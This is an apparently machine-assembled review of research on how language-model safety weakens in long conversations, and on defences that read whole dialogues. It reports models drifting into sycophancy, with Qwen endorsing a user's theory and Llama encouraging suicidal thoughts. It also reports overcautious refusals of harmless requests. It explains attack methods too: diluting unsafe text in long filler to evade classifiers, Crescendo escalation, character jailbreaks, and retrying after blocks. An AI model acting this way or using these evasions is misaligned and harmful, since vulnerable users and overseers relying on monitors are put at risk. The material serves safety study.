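An instruction can also keep affecting a model through the text the model wrote while following it. After a model had written freely for 512 tokens, a simple program could still usually identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of the output, but not the prompt's details or wording. The model had started in that language and kept using it because its own earlier words were in it. Refusals may persist in the same way, since a chatbot that has turned down several requests has those refusals in its context even if the rule behind them has less influence. This fits the earlier finding that inserting a refusal into an attack lowers compliance.

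### A causal test on safety classifiers

The clearest experiment on dilution concerns safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe so that companies can screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and ran 15 classifier configurations on the result. As the total length grew from 256 words to 32,768, the share of unsafe passages the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost nothing, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%. The classifiers still recognised safe text about as often as before, so they hadn't become worse in general.

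Adding filler makes the text longer and the unsafe passage a smaller part of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts by repeating the unsafe passage until it reached the same length.

| Text | Unsafe texts caught at 256 words | Unsafe texts caught at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in harmless filler | 76% | 25% |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% |

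When Chen and colleagues repeated the unsafe passage, detection fell by 18 points instead of 51, so about two thirds of the loss came from dilution. The attention measurements support this. In six classifiers they examined closely, the passage's share of attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value when they added filler, but rose when they repeated the passage.

The other 18 points suggest that length has some effect of its own, perhaps because the classifiers were trained on short texts. The true effect could be larger, since thousands of words of repeated harmful text are more alarming than a single passage, and this might have hidden part of the effect of length.

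Two further interventions support dilution as the cause. When Chen and colleagues gave the classifiers only the unsafe passage, detection rose from 48% to 70%. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead, it fell to 24%, so shortening the text helps only if the evidence stays in. They also increased attention to the passage eightfold in the heads that normally pick it out, which raised detection by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had no useful effect. Attention to the passage therefore has a causal effect on detection, but restoring it in a few heads recovers only part of the loss.

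Filler from real conversations also makes unsafe text harder to detect. With filler from WildChat, the six classifiers' average detection rate fell from 69% to 27%. Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard 4 to label every reply in their 50-reply experiment. In the Wikipedia test, that classifier's detection rate fell from 56% to 7%. If it read the whole exchange when it labelled a late reply, it probably missed more unsafe replies late than early, and safety would have declined more steeply than Salmani and Lewis reported.

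### Giving the model less to read

If dilution is the problem, shortening the text may help, depending on how it is done. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested compression in which an encoder converts the context into a more compact form for the model to read. Models then refused harmful requests substantially less often, both on two public benchmarks and on the paper's own requests. They still almost never refused safe requests. The compressed form may keep the subject of a request but lose whatever normally triggers a refusal. A summary in words could have a different effect.

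Chen and colleagues kept the words but split the text into segments of 64 to 512 words. Their method, chunked detection, runs the classifier on each segment and flags the whole text if any segment is unsafe. The unsafe passage then makes up a large part of at least one segment. Average scores rose by about 22 points across six classifiers and five test sets. Another method, which sharpens the focus of the attention heads that detect unsafe text, gained about 13 points with hardly any extra computation.

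Splitting increases the risk of false alarms, because each segment is another chance to make one. At 512 words per segment, a text of 32,768 words has 64 segments. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, independently of one another, it would flag 47% of harmless texts of that length. Scores still rose on the three test sets where false alarms lowered the score, but those sets contained far more unsafe text than ordinary chats do.

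Chunked detection also works only when the harm is all in one place. A classifier that processes 512 words at a time would be good at finding one dangerous paragraph in a long chat but poor at detecting gradual escalation, because that requires the earlier messages as context.

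## Do safeguards weaken in ordinary long conversations?

Many long conversations involve no attack. A person in distress may return to the same chat for weeks, a child may keep asking follow-up questions, and someone with an unusual theory may discuss it for hours with a chatbot that agrees. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Published tests partly support this, but the decline depends heavily on the model and the topic.

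### What OpenAI acknowledged

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". As an example, it wrote that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but might give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

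The model's weights stay fixed, but its trained behaviour can appear less reliably as the context grows. OpenAI also separately reported that the classifiers that block dangerous content sometimes underestimated how severe it was. A harmful reply can therefore reach a user because of the filter as well as the model.

OpenAI said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had prompted the statement, but it didn't identify the cases. That week, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* covered a lawsuit by Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple who allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI has denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager and said that ChatGPT encouraged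 the user to seek help.

### What incident reports can show

A transcript from such a case can show that a chatbot recommended a hotline on one day and failed to on another, and what the user wrote in between. That isn't enough to establish that the length of the conversation caused the failure, because we don't know how the model would have answered the same message in a new chat, or how many equally long conversations on the same subject went well.

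Long conversations would dominate incident reports even if safeguards never weakened, because they give a model more chances to fail. If every message about suicide had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous reply, a user who sent ten messages would have about a 1% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply, and a user who sent 1,000 would have about a 63% chance.

Comparing long chats with short ones would mix the effect of length with the effects of the person and the subject. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide for months is probably in a worse state than someone who mentions it once, and may write messages that are harder to answer well. Most short conversations are about other subjects.

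OpenAI's statement is better evidence than a single case, because the company can examine very many conversations and had little to gain from the admission. But OpenAI gave no failure rates and didn't explain how it had ruled out these other explanations.

### What OpenAI changed and measured

A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. On 3 October, it also updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

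OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first results later that month. The company built a new set of long conversations from real situations, choosing those in which models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. It also reported that the October version responded more safely to requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and that its safety held up better over long conversations, which implies that safety fell further in the version it was compared with.

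Such failures are hard to measure in real use, partly because the conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The models' replies are also hard to judge, and clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

In its system card for GPT-5.1 (its report on the model's safety tests), OpenAI describes its pre-release tests as typically very long conversations seeded with bad replies from earlier models. This is a sensible stress test, but a failure may be due to the seeded replies rather than the length of the conversation.

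OpenAI later added tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply, while the added tests grade every reply. The scores below, from the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), are the shares of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
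|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

The self-harm score rose sharply with GPT-5.2 Instant and then fell. GPT-5.2 Instant gave unsafe replies 2.4% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Instant did so 8.7% of the time. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant, and doesn't say whether the drop since GPT-5.2 Instant could be due to chance. The simulated users are adversarial, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users get an unsafe reply.

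The scores also don't show when in a conversation the failures occurred, or how many conversations contained one. If every conversation had ten replies, a rate of 8.7% could mean that about 9% of conversations were unsafe throughout, or that 87% contained a single unsafe reply.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) described further training to recognise warning signs that emerge gradually. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate was at most two thirds, since a higher rate would have risen above 100%. That is far below the 95% reported in October, presumably because the cases were different and harder, so the scores can't be treated as a trend.

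A model can fail late in a conversation even if its safeguards haven't weakened, because an ordinary-looking request may be dangerous only in light of hints the user gave much earlier. Connecting those hints is harder than responding to one explicit message. Starting a new chat would remove any effect of length, but it would also remove the hints. OpenAI therefore introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

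OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports significant gains on tests in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends.

### Children who keep asking

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) measured the change from turn to turn directly in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*. Their benchmark, KIDBench, tests how models respond to children aged 7 to 11. In its multi-turn part, a language model plays a child whose follow-up questions can gradually draw the assistant towards an unsuitable answer. This part has ten scenarios for each of ten topics, and each conversation has five questions and five replies.

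Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores each reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities: safe content, suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries. The benchmark then fits a straight line to the average of the five scores:

Q(i,t) = β₀ + β₁ × t + u(i) + error

Q(i,t) is the average score of reply t in conversation i, and u(i) accounts for some conversations scoring higher than others throughout. The degradation slope is −β₁, the number of points lost per turn. A slope of 0.2 means the score falls by about 0.8 points between the first reply and the fifth.

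When the instructions stated the child's age, the slopes ranged from 0.01 for GPT-5 Mini and Gemma 4 31B to 0.22 for Llama 3.2 3B. Three Llama models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B declined much faster than the other seven models. These are the average slopes for the two groups, calculated from the published figures:

| Topic | Five fastest-declining models | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and mental health | 0.36 | 0.03 |
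| Sexual content and boundaries | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Online safety and privacy | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Physical health and safety | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Family, friends and relationships | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Hate and bias | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Aggression and bullying | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| School conduct | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Harmless questions | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Sexual content was the only topic on which the steadier group clearly declined, mostly because of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the child's age wasn't stated, average scores across all 12 models fell most steeply on family matters (0.17) and sexual content (0.16), while replies to harmless questions got slightly better. Stating the age raised the scores but didn't significantly change how fast they fell.

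The nearly flat line for harmless questions suggests that five turns do little damage by themselves. On the sensitive topics, the later questions may be harder because the simulated child is steering the conversation towards a goal. Asking the fifth question at the start of a new conversation would help to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of harder questions.

A model's score can also fall without the model giving way. Arif and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to more generic refusals and less emotional support, particularly in the Llama models. A curt refusal serves an upset child badly, but a model that refuses has not given in to pressure. That explanation fits Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B less well, because their scores for safe content alone fell by 0.17 points per turn, about as fast as their overall scores.

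The benchmark's other measure, peak quality drop, is the first score minus the lowest of the four later scores. It will usually be positive even if the scores only fluctuate at random, because the first of five random scores is the lowest only one time in five. The slopes don't have this bias, but each slope for a single model and topic is based on only ten conversations. Also, nobody has calibrated the judge's scores against human experts' scores.

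### Drift away from the usual character

Some subjects might cause more trouble than others because they change the character the model is playing. Developers train a chat model to play a helpful assistant, but it can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) for what distinguishes the assistant from those other characters.

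The researchers had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself and as 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. They then averaged the model's internal representations for each character. They subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's normal replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual one.

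The researchers tracked this position through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed in their usual range when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

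Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message strongly predicted the position of the next reply (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect prediction) but barely predicted how far the position had moved since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. If so, a model drifts in a therapy-like chat mainly because the user's messages become more emotional, and the same message might have nearly the same effect at turn 1. But the analysis doesn't directly compare how well the latest message and the previous position predict the next position, and the user's messages also depend on the conversation so far.

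One of their case studies also suggests that drift can reverse. A jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, which moved it far from its usual position. Requests for ordinary explanations then gradually brought it back. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but after this it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

When the researchers asked a model to play a character and then asked it a harmful question, the position of its first reply correlated moderately with how often it answered harmfully (0.39 to 0.52). Models near their usual position very rarely gave harmful answers, but a model far from it isn't necessarily harmful. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon often gives harmful answers.

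In one of the other case studies, a user kept rejecting Qwen's cautious answers about whether it was conscious. Qwen gradually began to endorse the user's theory, and kept doing so after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama grew closer to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such conversations are. None of the simulated conversations lasted for weeks, unlike those in the user histories that Jain and colleagues collected.

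The proposed remedy, activation capping, stops the model's internal state from moving too far along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the representation at one layer of the model, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the formula leaves h unchanged. For example, if v has length 1, τ is 10 and the position is 7, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 10.

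Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies to character-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Those jailbreaks had succeeded at least 65% of the time, so at least about a quarter would still work. When the researchers replayed the case studies with capping on and the same user messages, Qwen's replies no longer endorsed the user's theory, and Llama's replies recognised the signs of distress.

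Capping requires access to a model's internals, and the researchers haven't tested it on frontier models or on models that reason before they answer.

### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They studied how well models keep to a task, not whether they stay safe. In one experiment, a model had to rewrite a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user made conflicting requests. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations.

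They measured drift as a divergence, D, between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. It is zero when the two are identical. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall after it has been high, and on average it stops changing at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B on the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a force that pulls the model back.

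Random variation would produce the same pattern. After a high roll of a die, the next roll is usually lower even though the rolls are independent, and fitting this equation to a long series of rolls would give a b close to −1. The values for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05. A slow rise with that much noise around it could give a similar slope, and an eight-turn run has only seven changes from which to detect the rise.

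The measured divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band, which is evidence against rapid deterioration over these short runs. We can infer little from it about a conversation that continues for weeks.

Reminding the simulated customers of their goals at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average divergence by 6–12% and raised another model's ratings of how well they kept to their goals and character from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. On the rewriting task, the estimated level with reminders fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The 17.6 estimate is doubtful because b was −2.44 with reminders. At that value, the equation makes each deviation larger than the last and opposite in direction, so the divergence would never settle.

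## Which defences read the whole conversation, and do they work?

A filter that judges each message alone can let through every step of a gradual escalation. Defences that read the whole conversation catch many more of these attacks, at least over the first ten turns or so. But they also block some harmless conversations, and persistent attackers still get past them fairly often.

### Adding up risk from turn to turn

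Suppose a family uses a chatbot to plan a surprise party, and the chatbot must keep the date secret from the guest of honour. A filter scores each message from 0 to 10 for how directly it asks about the date, and blocks any that scores 7 or more. The guest of honour asks six questions, starting with whether people will need coats and ending with which weekend the hotel is full. The questions score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The filter passes all of them, but together the answers give away the date.

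The filter could catch this by combining the scores. It might keep the highest score so far, add up all the scores, or use a decaying sum, D(t), in which older scores count for less:

D(t) = s(t) + 0.8 × D(t−1)

Here s(t) is the score of message t. The table shows when each rule raises an alarm, with a threshold of 7 for the latest and highest scores and 10 for the two sums. Only the guest of honour is seeking something they shouldn't have.

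| User | Scores | Latest score | Highest score | Running sum | Decaying sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest of honour | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Never | Never | From message 4 | From message 5 |
| Cousin making small talk | 1 every time | Never | Never | From message 10 | Never |
| Cousin who asks for the date once | 1, 1, 7, then 1 every time | Message 3 only | From message 3 | From message 4 | Never |
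| Caterer | 3 every time | Never | Never | From message 4 | From message 5 |

Keeping the highest score catches nothing that the latest score misses, and a cousin who asks for the date once stays blocked for the rest of the conversation. The running sum catches the guest of honour but eventually blocks everyone, because it never goes down. The decaying sum avoids this, since a steady score of 1 can never push it above 5. But it blocks the caterer, who needs to know about the party, at the same message as the guest of honour. A threshold of 15 would let the caterer through but would not catch the guest of honour until the last question. Old scores also fade from the decaying sum, so with three irrelevant messages between each question and the next, the guest of honour's total would peak at about 9.

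The choice of threshold rule matters only when individual messages look mild. *HRGuard* (2026), which screens conversations for relationship manipulation, compared a threshold on the latest score, a threshold on the accumulated score and a combination of the two. All three gave nearly identical results because the attackers' individual messages already scored well above the thresholds.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a system that runs several checks and records which one blocks a request first. On requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful prompts, the check on the user's intent made 89 of the 92 blocks. On Crescendo conversations, which escalate gradually, that check made none of the 50 blocks, while a check on consistency made 48.

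Conventional safety classifiers, often called guard models, also perform poorly against multi-turn attacks. In *D-Judge* (2026), the best one cut the average success rate of five such attacks only from 58.3% to 40.4%.

### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

The scores in the party example measure how risky each question looks, not how much the guest of honour has learned, which depends on the answers. For example, the guest might be able to work out the date from a precise reply to the fourth question but not from a vague one.

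*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation so far and the reply the chatbot is about to send. It looks for the first reply that would leave the user with enough information to carry out a harmful goal. Blocking any earlier would cut off a conversation that is still harmless, and by the next turn the user would already have the information.

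To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 attack dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity and marked this turn in each. They added 8,000 harmless dialogues that use similar technical vocabulary. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pass or block each reply, first by imitation and then with rewards that depended on when it blocked. Wei, Lee and Erichson found that rewarding each decision only for its immediate result works about as well. The table compares TurnGate with four monitors that had no such training.

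| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Attacks blocked at the right turn | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, whole exchange | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen Guard | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

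Giving a monitor the whole conversation isn't enough. Both guard models received the full dialogue and the candidate reply, and Llama Guard still missed nearly every attack. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it saw the replies than when it saw only the user's messages, though the two setups also used different instructions. Most of TurnGate's advantage therefore seems to come from its training. The labels for individual turns matter too. A version of TurnGate trained only on whether the whole dialogue was harmful missed 8.9% of attacks, but it passed only 60.9% of harmless dialogues.

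Counting early blocks, which still stop the attack, TurnGate stopped about 82% of attacks. It also blocked 16.6% of the harmless dialogues. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack and these rates applied, only about one block in 200 would stop an attack. Ordinary conversations should cause fewer false alarms than these dialogues, which Shen and colleagues designed to resemble attacks, but the false alarm rate would have to be far lower for most blocks to be correct.

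Shen and colleagues also let an attacker respond to TurnGate's blocks by going back and trying another route. The attack succeeded 26% of the time with one round of attempts and nearly 68% with five. Five independent rounds with a 26% chance each would succeed at least once 78% of the time, so the extra chances are enough to explain the rise, and there is no sign that TurnGate weakened under repeated attack. The higher success rate still matters to a company that needs to keep the information from getting out.

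TurnGate also does worse on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. When tested on chemistry, the cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of attacks and blocked 26.1% of harmless dialogues, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% for the chemistry version.

Shen and colleagues say the monitor is small enough to add negligible delay per turn. But it needs the complete reply before it can decide, so a service using it couldn't show users the reply word by word.

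### Assessing the conversation before answering

A chatbot can also do its own monitoring. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short assessment before every reply. The model first lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, choosing from 11 types such as gradual escalation, emotional pressure and claims of authority. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user's intent and for a malicious one, and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it scores the conversation's risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

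The two readings are there to stop the model from refusing whenever a subject sounds sensitive. Miah and colleagues compared TRACE with other defences on seven multi-turn attacks and two sets of sensitive but harmless requests:

| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted for conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
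| Safety reminders, adapted for conversations | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR, which reasons about safety but was not designed for conversations | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE combined safety and helpfulness better than the other defences tested. It also held up against two attacks absent from the training data, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, and the same training worked about as well on Qwen3-8B. However, the harmless requests were single prompts, so they show that TRACE allows harmless questions on sensitive subjects, but not whether it would keep doing so through a long series of follow-up questions.

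TRACE flagged signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at turn 1 and 85% by turn 7, when it declined 76% of the time. In harmless conversations on ordinary subjects, it flagged almost nothing at any turn. A model trained this way can therefore flag manipulation more often as an escalation continues. Some of the rise comes from selection, though, because attacks such as Crescendo stop when they succeed, so the conversations that reach turn 7 are mostly those in which the model has not yet complied.

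The assessment adds about 250 tokens to each reply in a harmless conversation and about 520 in an attack. Repeated attempts still help an attacker. With TRACE, the success rate rose from 11.7% after three separate single-prompt attempts to 38.3% after ten, compared with 90.8% after ten without it. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the list of 11 signs could write messages that avoid them.

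A user with a genuine reason can show some of the same signs. The shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting methods, for example, is making a claim about their job. The innocent reading gives the model a way to accept such a claim, but tests that use single prompts can't show whether the model accepts it after refusing.

Other defences arrange these steps differently. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also trains the model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before it replies. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes an earlier system in which a separate moderator reads the dialogue and warns the model, which cut attack success by 51.2%. *THRD* (2026) needs no training. It judges the whole history, but it checks each reply only after sending it and uses the result in the next turn. This suits attacks that build up slowly, but it can let through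 the reply that TurnGate tries to stop. *SpecGuard* (2026) criticises existing monitors for not defining a violation explicitly, and defines it as a rule about the sequence of turns that a program can check.

### The shape of a conversation

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tried to predict the outcome of an attack without judging whether its content was harmful. They converted each message into a list of numbers, as Li, Krishnan and Padman did, and treated each list as a point on the conversation's path. They measured the path's length, how directly it moved from start to end, whether it doubled back, and when it made unusual jumps.

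Researchers ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, with a limit of eight turns, and trained simple classifiers to tell the successful attacks from the failures. The classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

Nearly all of that came from the length of the conversation. Attacks stopped when they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because a longer conversation also has a longer path. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Only about 30% of the attacks that the classifiers predicted would succeed did so, compared with 22%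 of all attacks in that test.

The AUROC was still 0.61 with only the first two turns, while Llama Guard did no better than guessing with the first four. This early warning is weak, and it covers only some attacks because the test required six turns, which left out about seven in eight of the successful ones. The classifiers learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones, and the test contained no harmless conversations, so the results give no false-alarm rate for a real service.

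The published figures allow a rough estimate of the hazard, the chance that an attack still running will succeed on a given turn. About 61% of the attacks succeeded within the first five turns, an average hazard of 17% per turn. Of the attacks that reached turn 6, 22% succeeded by turn 8, or about 8% per turn. Attacks were therefore less likely to succeed on later turns, as we'd expect if the easiest requests succeeded first.

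### Classifiers that read both sides

Anthropic uses classifiers to screen conversations with its Claude models. Its earlier system had one classifier for what the user wrote and another for what the model wrote, so an attacker could get past them by having the model produce harmful material that looked innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces them with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply as the model writes it, in the context of the conversation. Unlike TurnGate, it doesn't have to wait for the whole reply.

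Anthropic had people try to break both systems. Against the exchange classifier, they found only one universal jailbreak (a method that works across many harmful questions), and it took 100 hours to find.

Running a large classifier on everything would take a lot of computing, so the final system works in two stages. A probe, a very simple classifier, reads the numbers Claude computes internally while it processes the text. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computing. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, and only those go to the more powerful classifier. The two-stage system needs a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier would need alone, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computing needed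 to run the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the earlier system, according to United Nations University. This is the most useful false-alarm figure for any of these defences because it comes from real users. It is far below TurnGate's 16.6%, although TurnGate's test was deliberately difficult. If the 0.05% rate applies to each exchange and the errors are independent, about 2% of harmless conversations with 40 exchanges would have at least one false refusal. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so a chemistry teacher might get several false refusals and most people none.

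These figures don't show whether the classifier works as well at message 100 as at message 2. It may not, since most of the classifiers tested in *LongGuard* missed far more short unsafe passages when the surrounding text was longer.

### Training on whole dialogues

Developers can also train the chatbot itself on long attacks. *SaFeR-Steer* does this with two small models that read images as well as text. The models first imitate safe and helpful replies from 12,934 dialogues of up to ten turns. They then practise against a tutor, another language model that scores each reply and writes the next attack in response to it. The reward for a whole dialogue is:

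R = λ × (worst turn) + (1 − λ) × (average turn)

The first term stops nine good replies from offsetting one dangerous one. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst turn counts.

In test dialogues of up to ten turns, the estimated share with no failure through all ten rose from 4% to 71%. A reply counts as a failure if its safety score is below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. But a bare refusal scores only 0 under the scoring guide, so some of the failures are just curt refusals. If only harmful replies count as failures, the share rose from 9% to 80%, and the average hazard (the chance of failing at a given turn after no earlier failure) fell from about 21% per turn to about 2%.

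Looking only at the last reply would make the trained models seem safer than they are. The smaller model failed on the last turn in 2.6% of dialogues, but gave at least one unsafe reply in 32%.

Training on conversations also worked much better than training on single prompts. Under the same multi-turn test, the smaller model's safety score was 17 after the full training on single prompts and 56 after the full training on dialogues. The test dialogues came from the same process as the training dialogues, however, so an independent test is more informative. On SafeMT, a separate benchmark, attacks on the smaller model succeeded at these rates:

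| Turns in the dialogue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% |

Training prevented about three quarters of the successes in two-turn dialogues but only 38% of those in eight-turn dialogues. The gains shrank with length even within the range the models had trained on, though the longer dialogues may also contain harder requests. Neither test went beyond ten turns, so there is no evidence that the gains last in longer conversations.

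### Reminders, summaries and fresh starts

Changing what the model reads takes fewer resources than training a new one. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, compared three approaches in 12-turn conversations. The first repeated a grounding prompt at intervals, the second gave the model a safety-minded persona once, and the third, a control, added nothing. Nine simulated users each went through all three, making 27 conversations. Two models scored how far the chatbot had endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

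Repeated grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with doing nothing, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.73. It did not do detectably better than the persona, differing by only 0.03 points, with an interval of about 0.2 points either way. So the pilot is evidence that saying something about safety helps, but not that repeating it helps more. With only nine simulated users, the pilot could easily have missed a small benefit from repetition, and such a benefit might appear only in conversations much longer than 12 turns.

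The judges never saw the interventions, but a simple classifier identified the approach from the chatbot's replies 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The judges might therefore have responded to the style of the replies as well as their content. Each conversation also received only one overall score, so the pilot can't show whether the interventions stopped a decline or just lowered the score from the start.

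The reminders that Miah and colleagues tested had a clearer drawback, since the model fully answered about a third fewer harmless requests when it received them. Warnings can also make a model too resistant to changing its factual answers, as the instruction to demand evidence did with Llama 3.3 70B. The grounding pilot measured only how much the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, so it didn't show whether a grounded chatbot would still accept a surprising but true claim.

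*Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that safety instructions in the prompt gave reasonable protection against attackers who sent many single prompts, but not against the multi-turn attacks Crescendo and ActorAttack. Two methods that adjust the model's weights or internal activity raised the failure rate of these multi-turn attacks by about 15 and 30 percentage points. Like the capping method for character drift, they require access to the model's internals. Safety instructions may also be weak partly because of their position, since the single refused example that protected Llama from many-shot prompts worked well only at the end. Split-softmax boosts attention to an early instruction, but it lowered the model's exam scores.

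Summaries have done little to help monitors so far. Shen and colleagues had a small model summarise each dialogue before a guard model judged it. Llama Guard still missed 99.0% of attacks, and Qwen Guard's miss rate rose from 78.8% to 81.5%. A summary of an escalating attack can read like a summary of ordinary research, because each step already looked harmless. A summariser trained to look for what the answers add up to might do better.

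Starting a new chat removes the earlier pressure, the model's concessions and the accumulated text all at once. Asking again in a new chat is a quick and sensible check for the quiz-writer who no longer trusts the answer about the lake, but starting over is a poor defence against someone with a harmful goal. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* shows that the later messages of an attack often work in a new conversation, and that dropping the record of failed attempts can help the attacker.

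### Longer conversations and several sessions

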